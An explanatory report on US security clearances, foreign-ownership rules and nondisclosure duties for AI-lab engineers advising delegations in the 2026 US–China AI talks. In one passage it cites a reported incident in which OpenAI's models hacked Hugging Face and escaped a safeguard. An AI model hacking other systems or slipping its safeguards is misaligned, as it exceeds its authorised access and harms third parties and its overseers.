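# Security clearances and confidentiality duties for company staff on government delegations

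## Closed talks between governments and the people allowed to attend

Governments that negotiate over a technology, or check whether another government is keeping its promises about one, often need help from the people who build it, many of whom work for companies. In the United States, company staff have advised on trade agreements, international telecommunications rules and export controls. The official talks on artificial intelligence that the US and Chinese governments opened in 2026 create a similar need for help from staff at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

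A company adviser works for a firm and advises a delegation or the government behind it. The adviser may need a personnel clearance, which is a finding that someone is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level, and will usually owe secrecy to both the government and the employer. To handle this double loyalty, governments can let the adviser keep representing the firm, make the adviser a temporary official, or keep company staff off the delegation and consult them beforehand. How well each arrangement works depends on whether secrets leak and whether private interests shift the government's position.

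### Who sits on a delegation

A delegation is the group of people a government formally sends to an international meeting, under one head. The head speaks for the government and decides who else may speak. Delegates, whom some bodies call representatives, can take the head's place at the table. Advisers provide expertise in law, finance or engineering, and they usually listen, pass notes and answer when the head asks. For example, the United Nations General Assembly's rules of procedure let a country send up to five representatives, five alternates and as many advisers and experts as it likes. The head can designate an adviser to act for the country in a committee, but not to take a seat in the full Assembly.

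Accreditation is a government's formal declaration that someone belongs to its delegation. Only the State Department can accredit members of American delegations to multilateral meetings, which are those with three or more parties. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Policy Governing the Selection of United States Delegations to Multilateral International Conferences* (1976) reproduces the State Department's criteria, which officials wrote because they thought delegations had grown too large to work. Each member must be indispensable to the meeting. Nobody qualifies through high rank, an employer's stake in the subject, or having helped to write the position papers. Everyone accredited represents the United States rather than an agency or organization. Companies are expected to contribute almost entirely at home, before the delegation leaves, and heads of delegation must tell the State Department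 if private Americans try to attach themselves to the group.

Those criteria do not, as written, cover meetings between two governments. In bilateral talks, each side generally draws up its own list and tells the other who is coming, so the official leading each delegation largely decides which advisers attend.

### What a closed session demands

A closed session is a meeting between governments whose proceedings the parties agree not to publish. Nuclear arms control provides an example with written rules. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. For both agreements they set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a compliance commission, which is a standing body where parties to an agreement discuss doubts about whether it is being kept. Its regulations,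 which the two governments adopted in May 1973, gave each side a commissioner and let each side bring whatever advisers and experts it thought necessary. They also required the commission to meet in private and to keep its proceedings confidential unless both commissioners expressly agreed to make them public.

For an expert attending the talks, this rule went further than ordinary secrecy law because it covered all of the proceedings, including harmless remarks, and one government could not lift it alone. This let the two sides speak candidly. Soviet officials used the commission to complain that the shelters American crews had put over Minuteman missile silos during construction work hid the silos from satellites. The Americans could explain the shelters, and later change their practice, without a public quarrel. Outsiders learned of the exchange mainly from a summary of compliance questions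 that the State Department gave the Senate in 1978.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission, which did the same job under the New START treaty of 2010, kept a looser form of the rule. Its work stayed confidential unless the two sides agreed otherwise, but documents recording its agreements were open by default. In its notes on individual sessions, the State Department said little more than that the delegations had met and discussed practical questions of implementation.

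A privacy rule of this kind conflicts with normal company practice because it bars an engineer returning from a week abroad from briefing a manager. But the rule is a promise between states, so it binds a private person only through something else, such as government employment, a signed nondisclosure agreement or a criminal statute.

### Four kinds of information in the room

Secrecy duties depend on whose information is at stake, and a single conversation can involve several owners. For example, an American delegation might want to tell a Chinese one about an AI incident like the one Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, in which OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026.

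Some of what the Americans knew might be classified information, which a government protects by law because disclosing it would harm national security. An intelligence report that a foreign group had copied the technique would probably be classified. Only an official with authority over that information could decide to share it.

A second kind of material would be sensitive but unclassified, such as a draft list of the incidents Washington is willing to report, or its fallback position if Beijing rejects the list. US law recognizes a category of this kind in trade negotiations, called trade-sensitive information, which is unclassified government information whose disclosure would harm the country's trade policy aims.

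The explanation of how the model got out and which safeguard failed might be the lab's trade secret, meaning business information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes steps to protect. The lab's engineer could not share it with the delegation without the lab's permission, and an engineer on loan from a competing lab arguably should not hear it at all.

The Chinese side may also share confidential information in reply, perhaps that one of its own labs has had a similar accident. The American government has no right to publish that information. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 US order on classified information, presumes that releasing information a foreign government supplied in confidence, without authorization, damages national security.

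The categories overlap. A flaw in a lab's model can be a trade secret, and it can also become the subject of a classified report once an intelligence agency confirms that someone is exploiting it. A clearance, which the next section explains, only establishes that its holder may be trusted with classified material, and does not entitle them to a company's secrets.

### Three dangers

The most familiar worry about company advisers is that their employers will benefit. An adviser who returns to work knowing what was discussed can help the employer without a leak in the usual sense. On September 20, 2026, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the talks with China excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. A chip company with an employee on the delegation might have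 known this before its competitors and planned its sales accordingly. An employer also benefits if its adviser persuades the government to adopt a testing method that the employer already uses.

A rival firm can lose even when the adviser's employer gains little. The delegation might discuss an accident at the rival's lab in front of the adviser, or the two governments might agree on rules that the rival cannot afford to follow. Roytburg makes a version of this point about the proposals that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI took to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace of development are easiest for a few well-funded companies. An adviser could recommend all of them in good faith and still hurt smaller firms and developers of open models.

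The last danger is that the other government learns too much. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have argued that AI safety talks give Washington a view of Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If they are right, Chinese officials can expect some of the same benefit. An engineer is a richer source than a diplomat because the engineer knows more and has less practice at declining to answer. Even an engineer's question can reveal which failures the American side has already seen.

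These dangers call for different remedies. Clearance investigators look for signs that someone might betray the country or be pressured into doing so. An engineer can easily pass that investigation and still see issues from an employer's point of view, while an adviser with no financial interest may reveal too much in casual conversation.

### The US–China AI dialogue since September 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Little was public about the format before September. On September 7, Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two unnamed people briefed on the planning who said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead for the United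 States. A White House official told Reuters that no AI meeting was planned for mid-September. Nine days later, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" at talks that weekend, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

The idea of self-policing comes from one of the two unnamed people in the same Reuters report, who said that Washington had floated a proposal to ask American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. One unnamed source is thin support for the phrase. The information-sharing part has somewhat more support, since Nikkei, by Stanciuc's account, also reported that the American side meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The proposal would give company staff a larger role than advising, because they would carry out the arrangement and make the initial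 decisions about what a foreign competitor should be told.

The talks took place in New York on September 20. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Greer and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang also took part. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, which he described as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. Stanciuc reported the following day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

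American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In this setting, the American officials in charge come from the Treasury and the trade representative's office, which already has a legal system for taking confidential advice from companies. It is not public whether anyone has used that system for the AI talks.

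The summit in Washington followed within days. On the morning of September 24, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Roytburg contrasts this with the notification plan that Trump's Treasury secretary had just put forward. An adviser in the New York sessions would have known more about the American position than a careful reader of the president's posts.

By September 26 both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet also announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named with the administration's preferred term for AI, with its next meeting due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. He notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page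 statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Neither report mentions a privacy rule like that of the arms control commissions, or any request that labs police themselves.

On November 10 Bessent gave a fuller agenda for the dialogue, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It would advance at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, and there would be a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A delegation would want a lab engineer to help discuss testing methods, and the engineer's employer would have a stake in that discussion.

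Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report on that interview, does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November round was a separate meeting or the leaders' conversation itself. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

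### Company staff and the working sessions

The only participants identified in the public record are Bessent, Greer, He and Li, along with unnamed "working-level teams" who continued the New York meetings into a second day. None of the accounts of New York or Shenzhen cited here mentions an AI lab employee in a working session. This is weak evidence that none took part, because those accounts do not list anyone below the four principals, and short news reports tend to leave out technical advisers.

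JPMorgan lent its Manhattan headquarters for the September meeting because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area, but Stanciuc reports that the bank took no part in the talks.

Chief executives have been far more visible, though in other settings. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang, then of Nvidia, and Tim Cook of Apple were on the expected guest list for Xi's state dinner in September, and the same group had been in Beijing in May, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. A dinner guest may well influence a president, but he is not on the delegation, and attending the dinner does not by itself give him access to the negotiating papers. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also spoke to the UN Security Council that week, where Amodei asked for a global alert system that resembles the channel Bessent had proposed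 to China. The resemblance does not show that Altman or Amodei contributed to the American proposal.

The government has also consulted companies privately. In May Bessent said that it was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which he called "very good partners", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He was talking about the capabilities of their coming models and did not say that the companies were helping to prepare for the talks with Beijing. If they were, that would fit the State Department's old preference for hearing from companies before a delegation leaves.

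Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' endorsement produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize what follows. Once the channel is running, someone will have to judge quickly, while Chinese officials wait for an answer, whether a model's odd behavior is a security event or a bug. A government without such people on its own staff will be tempted to borrow them from the labs, including the lab whose model caused the trouble.

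## How the US government clears companies and individuals

Before an AI lab's engineer can read classified papers for a negotiation, the US government usually has to grant the engineer a personnel clearance and the lab a facility clearance, which is a finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information. People working under a company's contract cannot see classified information until the government has cleared the company, however trustworthy they are.

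An agency can avoid the second finding by taking the engineer on as its own consultant or as a temporary official. It then clears the engineer under its own procedures, and the lab's status no longer matters. Company advisers on trade policy go through a separate vetting process, described in a later section.

The rules for companies used to be an operating manual. The Department of Defense (2020) turned it into a regulation, Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and also began requiring cleared company staff to report certain events in their lives. Jones, in *NISPOM in 2026*, dates the change to February 24, 2021, and notes that inspectors now check companies against a rule with the force of law.

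### Clearing a company

A company cannot apply for a security clearance itself. According to *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online version of its regulations, a government agency or a company that already holds a clearance must sponsor it. The company being sponsored must need access to classified information for a real government requirement. Sponsorship can start before the contract is awarded if bidders need to see classified material to prepare their bids.

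The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most such cases for the Pentagon, then examines the firm. The firm must exist under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the person in charge of monitoring insider threats all need personnel clearances, and the last two must be US citizens on the firm's staff. DCSA decides which other directors and executives need a clearance. The rest can stay uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified matters. Even the chief executive can be excluded while their own clearance is being decided, but the security officer cannot.

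To store classified material on its premises, a firm needs separate approval of its safeguards in addition to a facility clearance. The facility clearance is enough if the radar engineers read the files at an Air Force base and leave them there, but not if they want to take the files back to the office. Most delegation work would not need the second approval, which adds cost, because the briefing papers can stay in a government building.

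DCSA can also grant a limited clearance for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance". The sponsoring agency has to show a compelling need, explain why it wants the limits and formally accept the risk. No other agency can rely on the clearance. This looks suitable for a lab that the Treasury wants to consult about one negotiation, although the lab would still have to meet the ordinary requirements for its managers and owners.

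Jones explains that a cleared firm must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior management must send the government a written certification. DCSA also reviews firms itself. If it finds serious problems, it can invalidate the clearance, which stops the firm from winning new classified work but may let it finish existing contracts. It can revoke the clearance of a firm that will not or cannot protect secrets. A clearance also ends when the firm no longer needs it.

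### Foreign owners

A company with foreign investment can still be cleared. Under the same regulation in eCFR, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or damage classified work. DCSA counts this power even if the foreign interest has never used it. It also considers the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, the company's own record of illegal technology transfers, and whether a foreign government is among the owners.

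The company first files Standard Form 328, a declaration of its foreign interests. It has to file again when its answers change significantly, and it must tell DCSA when it begins negotiating a sale or merger with a foreign buyer. The next steps depend mostly on how much control the foreign party has over the company.

If a foreign pension fund bought a small stake in the radar firm, with no right to a board seat, a board resolution might be enough. The board would name the shareholder, describe the shares and certify that the fund would be kept away from classified information. It would then confirm every year that the arrangement still worked.

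If the fund could appoint a director but did not control the firm, DCSA might ask for a security control agreement. The board would have to include at least one cleared American from outside the company. The agreement puts no special limit on the classified information the firm can see.

A foreign company that bought the whole firm would have to give up some or most of its control. Under a special security agreement, it could keep a minority of board seats and a say in the business, but the government would normally also have to find that access serves the national interest before the firm could see Top Secret material and some other highly sensitive categories. Under a proxy agreement, the buyer would instead give up its votes to cleared Americans with no previous ties to either company, who would sit on the board and vote the foreign-owned shares. The buyer would keep its profits and could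 keep a veto over a few decisions, such as selling the firm. Because the buyer would have so little control, the firm could compete for any classified contract.

Under all of these agreements except the board resolution, the firm needs a permanent security committee of cleared directors, and DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. The firm also needs a plan for keeping non-citizen employees and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see, which can include different badges, escorts and separate work areas. Foreign loans and foreign customers can be a problem even if the firm has no foreign shareholders. DCSA may then ask the firm to change a loan, find other customers or separate the part of the business that does classified work.

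### Clearing an employee

Before the radar firm requests a clearance for one of its engineers, it must determine that the engineer's work on a classified contract requires access. The firm may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants and must keep the number to a minimum. The eCFR forbids it to build up "a cache of cleared employees", so an AI lab cannot clear fifty researchers in case the Treasury later wants their help.

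The engineer proves their citizenship, gives fingerprints and completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire covering relatives, jobs, foreign travel, debts and drug use. The firm's security officer checks that the form is complete but must not share its contents with the engineer's manager. A recruit can start the process before joining if the recruit and the firm have both committed to the job in writing.

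Investigators then check records and, where necessary, interview people. A Top Secret case gets a deeper investigation than a Secret one, and some agencies add a polygraph test. Officials called adjudicators decide the case using thirteen guidelines. The Director of National Intelligence issued these in December 2016, and they took effect in June 2017. They include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, finances, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. A problem under one guideline does not necessarily disqualify a person. Adjudicators consider how serious and how recent it was, but they resolve real doubt in favor of national security.

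If the decision is favorable, the engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government. The next section covers its restrictions and the penalties for breaking it. Even then, the engineer may see only the classified information their task requires, under the rule known as need to know. A Top Secret clearance for the radar program would not entitle them to see the Treasury's file on China. Someone responsible for that file would have to decide that the engineer's work on the talks required it.

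The government can grant temporary access while the full investigation continues, if nothing in the early checks counts against the applicant. This access normally lasts no more than a year. The government can withdraw it if something worrying turns up, and the applicant cannot appeal.

Most cleared people are now under continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert security officials, instead of being reinvestigated every five years or so. About 984,000 company staff were enrolled in the main DCSA program in 2026, roughly a quarter of the total, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. At the meeting where DCSA gave that figure, industry representatives complained that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new program and that nobody can tell them how long the alert will last. An engineer with an open alert could therefore be working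 normally at the lab but unavailable for a negotiation next month.

Cleared staff must also report certain foreign travel and foreign contacts. An engineer who met a Chinese official at an authorized session would be on government business, but a friendship they kept up afterwards by private message could well be reportable.

### How long it takes

The latest official average for company staff is 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. ClearanceJobs reported these figures from a DCSA presentation that also covered the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. For Top Secret, opening the case took 20 days, investigating it took 97 and deciding it took 126, so the investigation accounted for less than half of the wait.

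Other official figures are lower, mainly because they measure something else.

| What the figure covers | Period (fiscal year) | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff, all cases, start to finish | Latest, 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Company staff, fastest 90 percent, start to finish | First quarter, 2026 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole government, start to finish | First quarter, 2026 | 92 days | 205 days |
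| DCSA investigations only, fastest 90 percent | Third quarter, 2026 | 40 days | 60 days |

The second row comes from ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). DCSA has since started including the slowest cases, so the rise to 243 and 197 days does not measure how much the wait has grown. The government-wide averages come from Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* and include many new military recruits. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that this makes them a poor guide to what a company applicant can expect. Jones also found that officials first published the 92-day figure as 104 and later changed it without explanation.

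Officials like to publicize the last row. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government, announced in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that investigations were the fastest in more than a decade. But a faster investigation is of limited help to an applicant whose file then spends four months with an adjudicator. GAO, Congress's audit office, has found that agencies missed their targets for nearly every stage of the process and that first Top Secret clearances took steadily longer from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

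The wait could get longer. DCSA's pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Part of the growth came from continuous vetting, because alerts that need a human investigator tripled to 27,000 that quarter. The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start their jobs on a preliminary decision, but this estimate relies on incomplete reports from agencies, and permission to start a job does not in itself give access to classified information.

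These delays matter for the US–China dialogue because its meetings have come quickly. Washington and Beijing had announced their channel for AI incidents by September 26, 2026, and the two presidents met in Shenzhen 54 days later. At the average speed, an engineer who applied for a first Top Secret clearance on September 26 would receive it in late May 2027. In practice, a delegation leader who wants a lab engineer with full access has to pick someone who already holds a clearance or hope for temporary access.

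### Engineers who are not US citizens

Only US citizens can hold a full personnel clearance, so permanent residents are ineligible, even those from allied countries such as Canada. Naturalized citizens, including those born in China, are eligible on the same terms as people born in the United States, though the government will consider any close relatives abroad under its guideline on foreign influence.

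Non-citizens can sometimes receive a limited access authorization. Federal regulations in the eCFR restrict it to rare cases where the person has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency has to approve it. The case would be hard to make for general expertise in testing AI models, which many Americans have, but might be easier for the one researcher who designed the safeguard that failed.

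Even with the authorization, the researcher could see very little of what a delegation would want to discuss. The authorization never covers Top Secret information, intelligence, or anything a third government supplied in confidence. It covers other classified information only if the US government has decided that it can be released to the researcher's own country. The Canadian could not attend a classified briefing on what Chinese officials had privately told Washington, and a Chinese citizen could see only information the United States was willing to release to China. Non-citizens cannot receive temporary access to classified information while they wait for authorization.

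None of this necessarily keeps a non-citizen out of the meeting with the other government. If everyone follows the rules, the American delegation tells Chinese officials only what Washington has decided they may hear. Most of the classified material comes up in the preparation, which covers intelligence reports, assessments of Chinese labs and what to hold back. A non-citizen engineer could in principle answer a technical question in the meeting without having attended the briefing beforehand. But the head of the delegation might reasonably consider this more dangerous than useful, because the engineer would not know which answers to avoid.

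### Where the AI labs stand

Anthropic's case is the best documented. DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the company's lawsuit against the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). American intelligence and defense agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024.

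In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promised that cleared engineers would help the government run the company's models on classified systems, and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would also be involved. Under Part 117, employees can do such work for a company only if the company is also cleared, so OpenAI presumably had a facility clearance or expected to get one.

Other labs may also hold facility clearances. Companies are not allowed to use a facility clearance in their advertising, so a lab's silence is not good evidence that it has none. They are allowed to advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance.

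The use of a lab's model on classified systems does not show how many of the lab's employees hold clearances. The Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports an American official's account of tests in which the model found weaknesses in classified networks. The government can run such tests without showing the results to the model's developers. A court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Department of War used Claude.

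**Foreign investors.** Anthropic's investors in 2025 and 2026 included the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, so the company would have foreign interests to declare. Its voting rules make foreign control difficult. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a company owned by its founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors. Strategic business partners mainly hold shares without votes. DCSA would probably require no more than a board resolution for a foreign fund with a small stake and no board seat, though it would also look at loans, contracts and foreign revenue.

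Two US senators have questioned the Defense Secretary about Chinese investment in SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI. In a February 2026 letter, Warren and Kim (2026) cited reports based on court records that middlemen had been selling SpaceX shares to Chinese investors. They asked whether those investors had a closer relationship with the company than was previously known. Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed to the foreign-ownership rules as one of the safeguards against this sort of risk. The letter does not establish that any Chinese investor could influence SpaceX, but a company can only declare the owners it knows about, which is a weakness in the system. SpaceX's clearances would not carry over to xAI, because DCSA examines a parent and its subsidiary separately.

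For most labs, foreign-born researchers are a larger practical obstacle to clearance than foreign shareholders. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China. These star recruits are not a representative sample of the industry, and their birthplaces do not establish their current citizenship. Still, if a delegation needs the person who knows most about a particular model, there is a good chance that person will be ineligible for a clearance or have a complicated application.

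The government can also limit foreigners' access to unclassified AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic complied by turning the models off for every customer. The White House had restored access by July 1, according to *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026). This was an export control, not a clearance decision. A lab lending staff to a delegation would need to check both clearance rules and export controls, because a foreign engineer who sees no classified material may still need permission to work with the technology under discussion.

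The labs have been hiring security staff with long experience of handling secrets. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Some of these recruits may still be eligible for access to classified information from their old jobs, and the government can often reuse an earlier investigation. They are probably the people a lab can get into a classified meeting fastest, but few of them will be able to explain why a model misbehaved.

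Constantin reports that Anthropic also told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that foreign states might pressure its staff. Both labs now control access inside their offices, and Anthropic says it vets its staff strictly. These measures may make their employees safer to consult, but a company's own vetting does not count as a government clearance.

### Loyalty, reliability and the employer's interests

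Clearance adjudicators assess a fairly narrow question, whether a person is likely to betray, sell or mishandle secrets. Under the guideline on finances, they worry about debts that someone cannot pay and money that they cannot explain, because both can be signs of a spy or of someone whom a spy could bribe. An engineer with ten million dollars of properly declared stock in an AI lab looks rather safe on this test, even though that stock is the main reason to doubt that the engineer can give neutral advice about rules for AI labs.

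Another of the thirteen guidelines, on outside activities, mentions conflicts of interest. It covers conflicts between someone's outside work and their duty to protect secrets, such as a second job for a foreign company. The engineer's ordinary job at an American lab is the reason they enter the clearance system. Agencies can require some cleared people to disclose their finances, but in this setting they are mostly looking for unexplained wealth. DCSA examines the company in a similar way. It checks whether foreigners could use the firm to reach American secrets, not whether the firm would profit from the policy its staff are advising on.

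This makes sense for the radar firm. The Air Force knows that the firm wants to sell radar software, and it has contracting officers to bargain with it. But on a delegation, the engineer's advice might help decide which tests every lab in two countries has to run, and there may be nobody else in the room who can tell whether that advice is sound or just suits the firm.

Anthropic's case in 2026 shows that the government can distrust a company it has cleared. President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered agencies to stop using the company's products and labeled it a supply chain risk, after it refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had given Anthropic its Top Secret clearance while those restrictions were in place. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of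 California held that the measures were unlawful retaliation. By then, officials' only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that they could not trust it, and they cited its criticism in the press. The head of a delegation, however, can leave out a company's engineers without labeling the company a security risk.

The June dispute over foreign users is closer to what a delegation would face. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for a weekend to argue against the export control, Fortune reports. They were presumably among the people best able to explain what the models could do, but their employer's newest products were offline until the government changed its mind. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders also asked the government to lift the restriction, according to the Associated Press, so the company had outside support. Whatever clearances the engineers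 held, officials would still have needed someone without a stake in the answer to check what they said.

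## What the law forbids a company adviser to disclose

A clearance may let an AI lab's engineer read the Treasury's file on China, but it does not determine what the engineer can tell a manager about the talks. American law has no single duty of secrecy for advisers. Some duties come from criminal statutes that apply to everyone, and others apply only because the engineer agreed to them in writing. The Trade Secrets Act does not cover most company advisers.

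### Classified information

Before seeing anything classified, officials and company engineers sign the same contract, the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (SF 312). In 2013, nearly five million people held clearances and had to sign it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. Schnare (2023), in *Guidance on Clearance Holder Reporting and Training Requirements*, told outside members of the Commerce Department's advisory committees that anyone with a clearance from the department must sign SF 312 and take annual security training.

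The signer promises never to reveal classified information unless they have officially verified that the recipient is authorized to have it, or the responsible agency has given written permission. The promise covers conversations and documents, whether or not they are marked as classified, and information that officials are still deciding whether to classify. For example, an American official may classify the record of a Chinese official's closed-session remark days after an engineer hears it. An engineer who is unsure of a remark's status has to ask before repeating it.

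These obligations last for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. The signer must return classified material, which can include personal notes, on demand or when the work ends. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Industry Trade Advisory Committees Operations Manual* (2018) treats notes from a confidential discussion as copies and lets trade advisers read classified papers only on government premises.

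SF 312 also gives the government any money the signer makes from an unauthorized disclosure of classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court went further and awarded the government the profits from a book that it conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, contained nothing classified. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to show the agency anything he wrote about it before publication. He published the book, about the agency's work in Vietnam, without doing so, and had received about $60,000 in advances by the time the government sued. Six justices held that he had broken the CIA's trust by skipping the review and had to hand over his profits. They reasoned that damages would have been nearly impossible to calculate and that a trial over them might have forced the agency to reveal more secrets. The three dissenters replied that no statute or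 contract provided for this penalty and that Snepp had not revealed anything confidential.

It is unclear how far the ruling extends to a lab engineer. The Court emphasized how much trust a CIA job involves, and Snepp had explicitly agreed to the review. The 2013 edition of SF 312 contains no such agreement. A 2023 edition added lines on pre-publication review, so an engineer who wants to write or lecture about the talks has reason to check which version they signed.

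The remedy is also harder for the government to use when an author contests it. The government sued John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, over his 2020 memoir. The judge seemed to accept that the book contained classified information, but he allowed Bolton's lawyer to take sworn testimony from people involved in the official review, according to Above the Law's *Bolton's Bet Pays Off Bigly* (2021). The Justice Department dropped the suit in June 2021.

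Criminal law applies whether or not someone has signed anything. Under the Espionage Act, willfully passing national defense information to a person not entitled to receive it can bring up to ten years in prison. Giving it to a foreign government, with intent or reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help the other country, can bring a life sentence and in some cases death. SF 312 lists these offenses and several others. An asterisk marks the few that do not apply to people outside the government, including one about officials who give classified information to foreign agents.

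Before a closed session, an engineer should know which classified facts, if any, the American side has decided to share. Encouragement from a senior colleague during the meeting is not enough, because that colleague may have no authority over the information.

The agreement allows lawful whistleblowing. Since 2013 it has stated that it does not override existing rights to communicate with Congress, or to report lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or a serious danger to the public to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. PolicyRisk's *Secrecy Agreements Used in Intelligence Activities* (2026) describes a similar statute for people outside the government who do intelligence work, under which their secrecy agreements must let them report violations of law to Congress or to an authorized official.

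If the engineer thought that American officials were illegally concealing an AI accident, they could report it to an inspector general but could not give classified details to a newspaper or the lab's board. The engineer might also have less protection against retaliation than an official would, because several of the whistleblower laws listed in SF 312 cover only federal employees or members of the military.

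### Unclassified government information

Much of what an adviser hears may be unclassified, such as which proposal Washington will make first. No general federal law makes it a crime for a private person to repeat it. Prosecutors have sometimes tried to use the laws on theft and fraud, with mixed results. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's confidential plans for changing its payment rates were not "property" or a "thing of value" under those laws.

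The government therefore relies heavily on ordinary nondisclosure agreements. These can cover unclassified information and specify who must approve a disclosure. If someone breaks one, the government can sue for breach of contract, ask a court to block further disclosure, or claim the person's profits.

Stephanie Winston Wolkoff, a volunteer adviser to Melania Trump, signed an agreement of this kind in August 2017. She needed written permission from the first lady, the first lady's chief of staff or the White House counsel's office before discussing her work with outsiders, according to Law Commentary's *Biden’s Justice Department Drops Lawsuit Against Melania’s Former Aide*. The Justice Department sued her in October 2020 for publishing a memoir without that permission, according to First Amendment Watch's *Justice Department Drops Case Against Former Aide to Melania Trump*. It wanted the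 book's profits placed in a trust for the government. The Jerusalem Post's *US drops lawsuit against former Melania Trump aide for tell-all book* reports that the department withdrew the case in February 2021 in a one-sentence filing. The case therefore never established whether the government can enforce such an agreement against an unpaid adviser from outside the government.

An engineer who told a manager about the US government's fallback position would be even harder to pursue. The leak would produce no book or royalties, and the government might never find out. Even if it did, it would have trouble showing what harm the leak had done. The more likely punishment is that officials would stop inviting the engineer, and perhaps anyone else from the lab.

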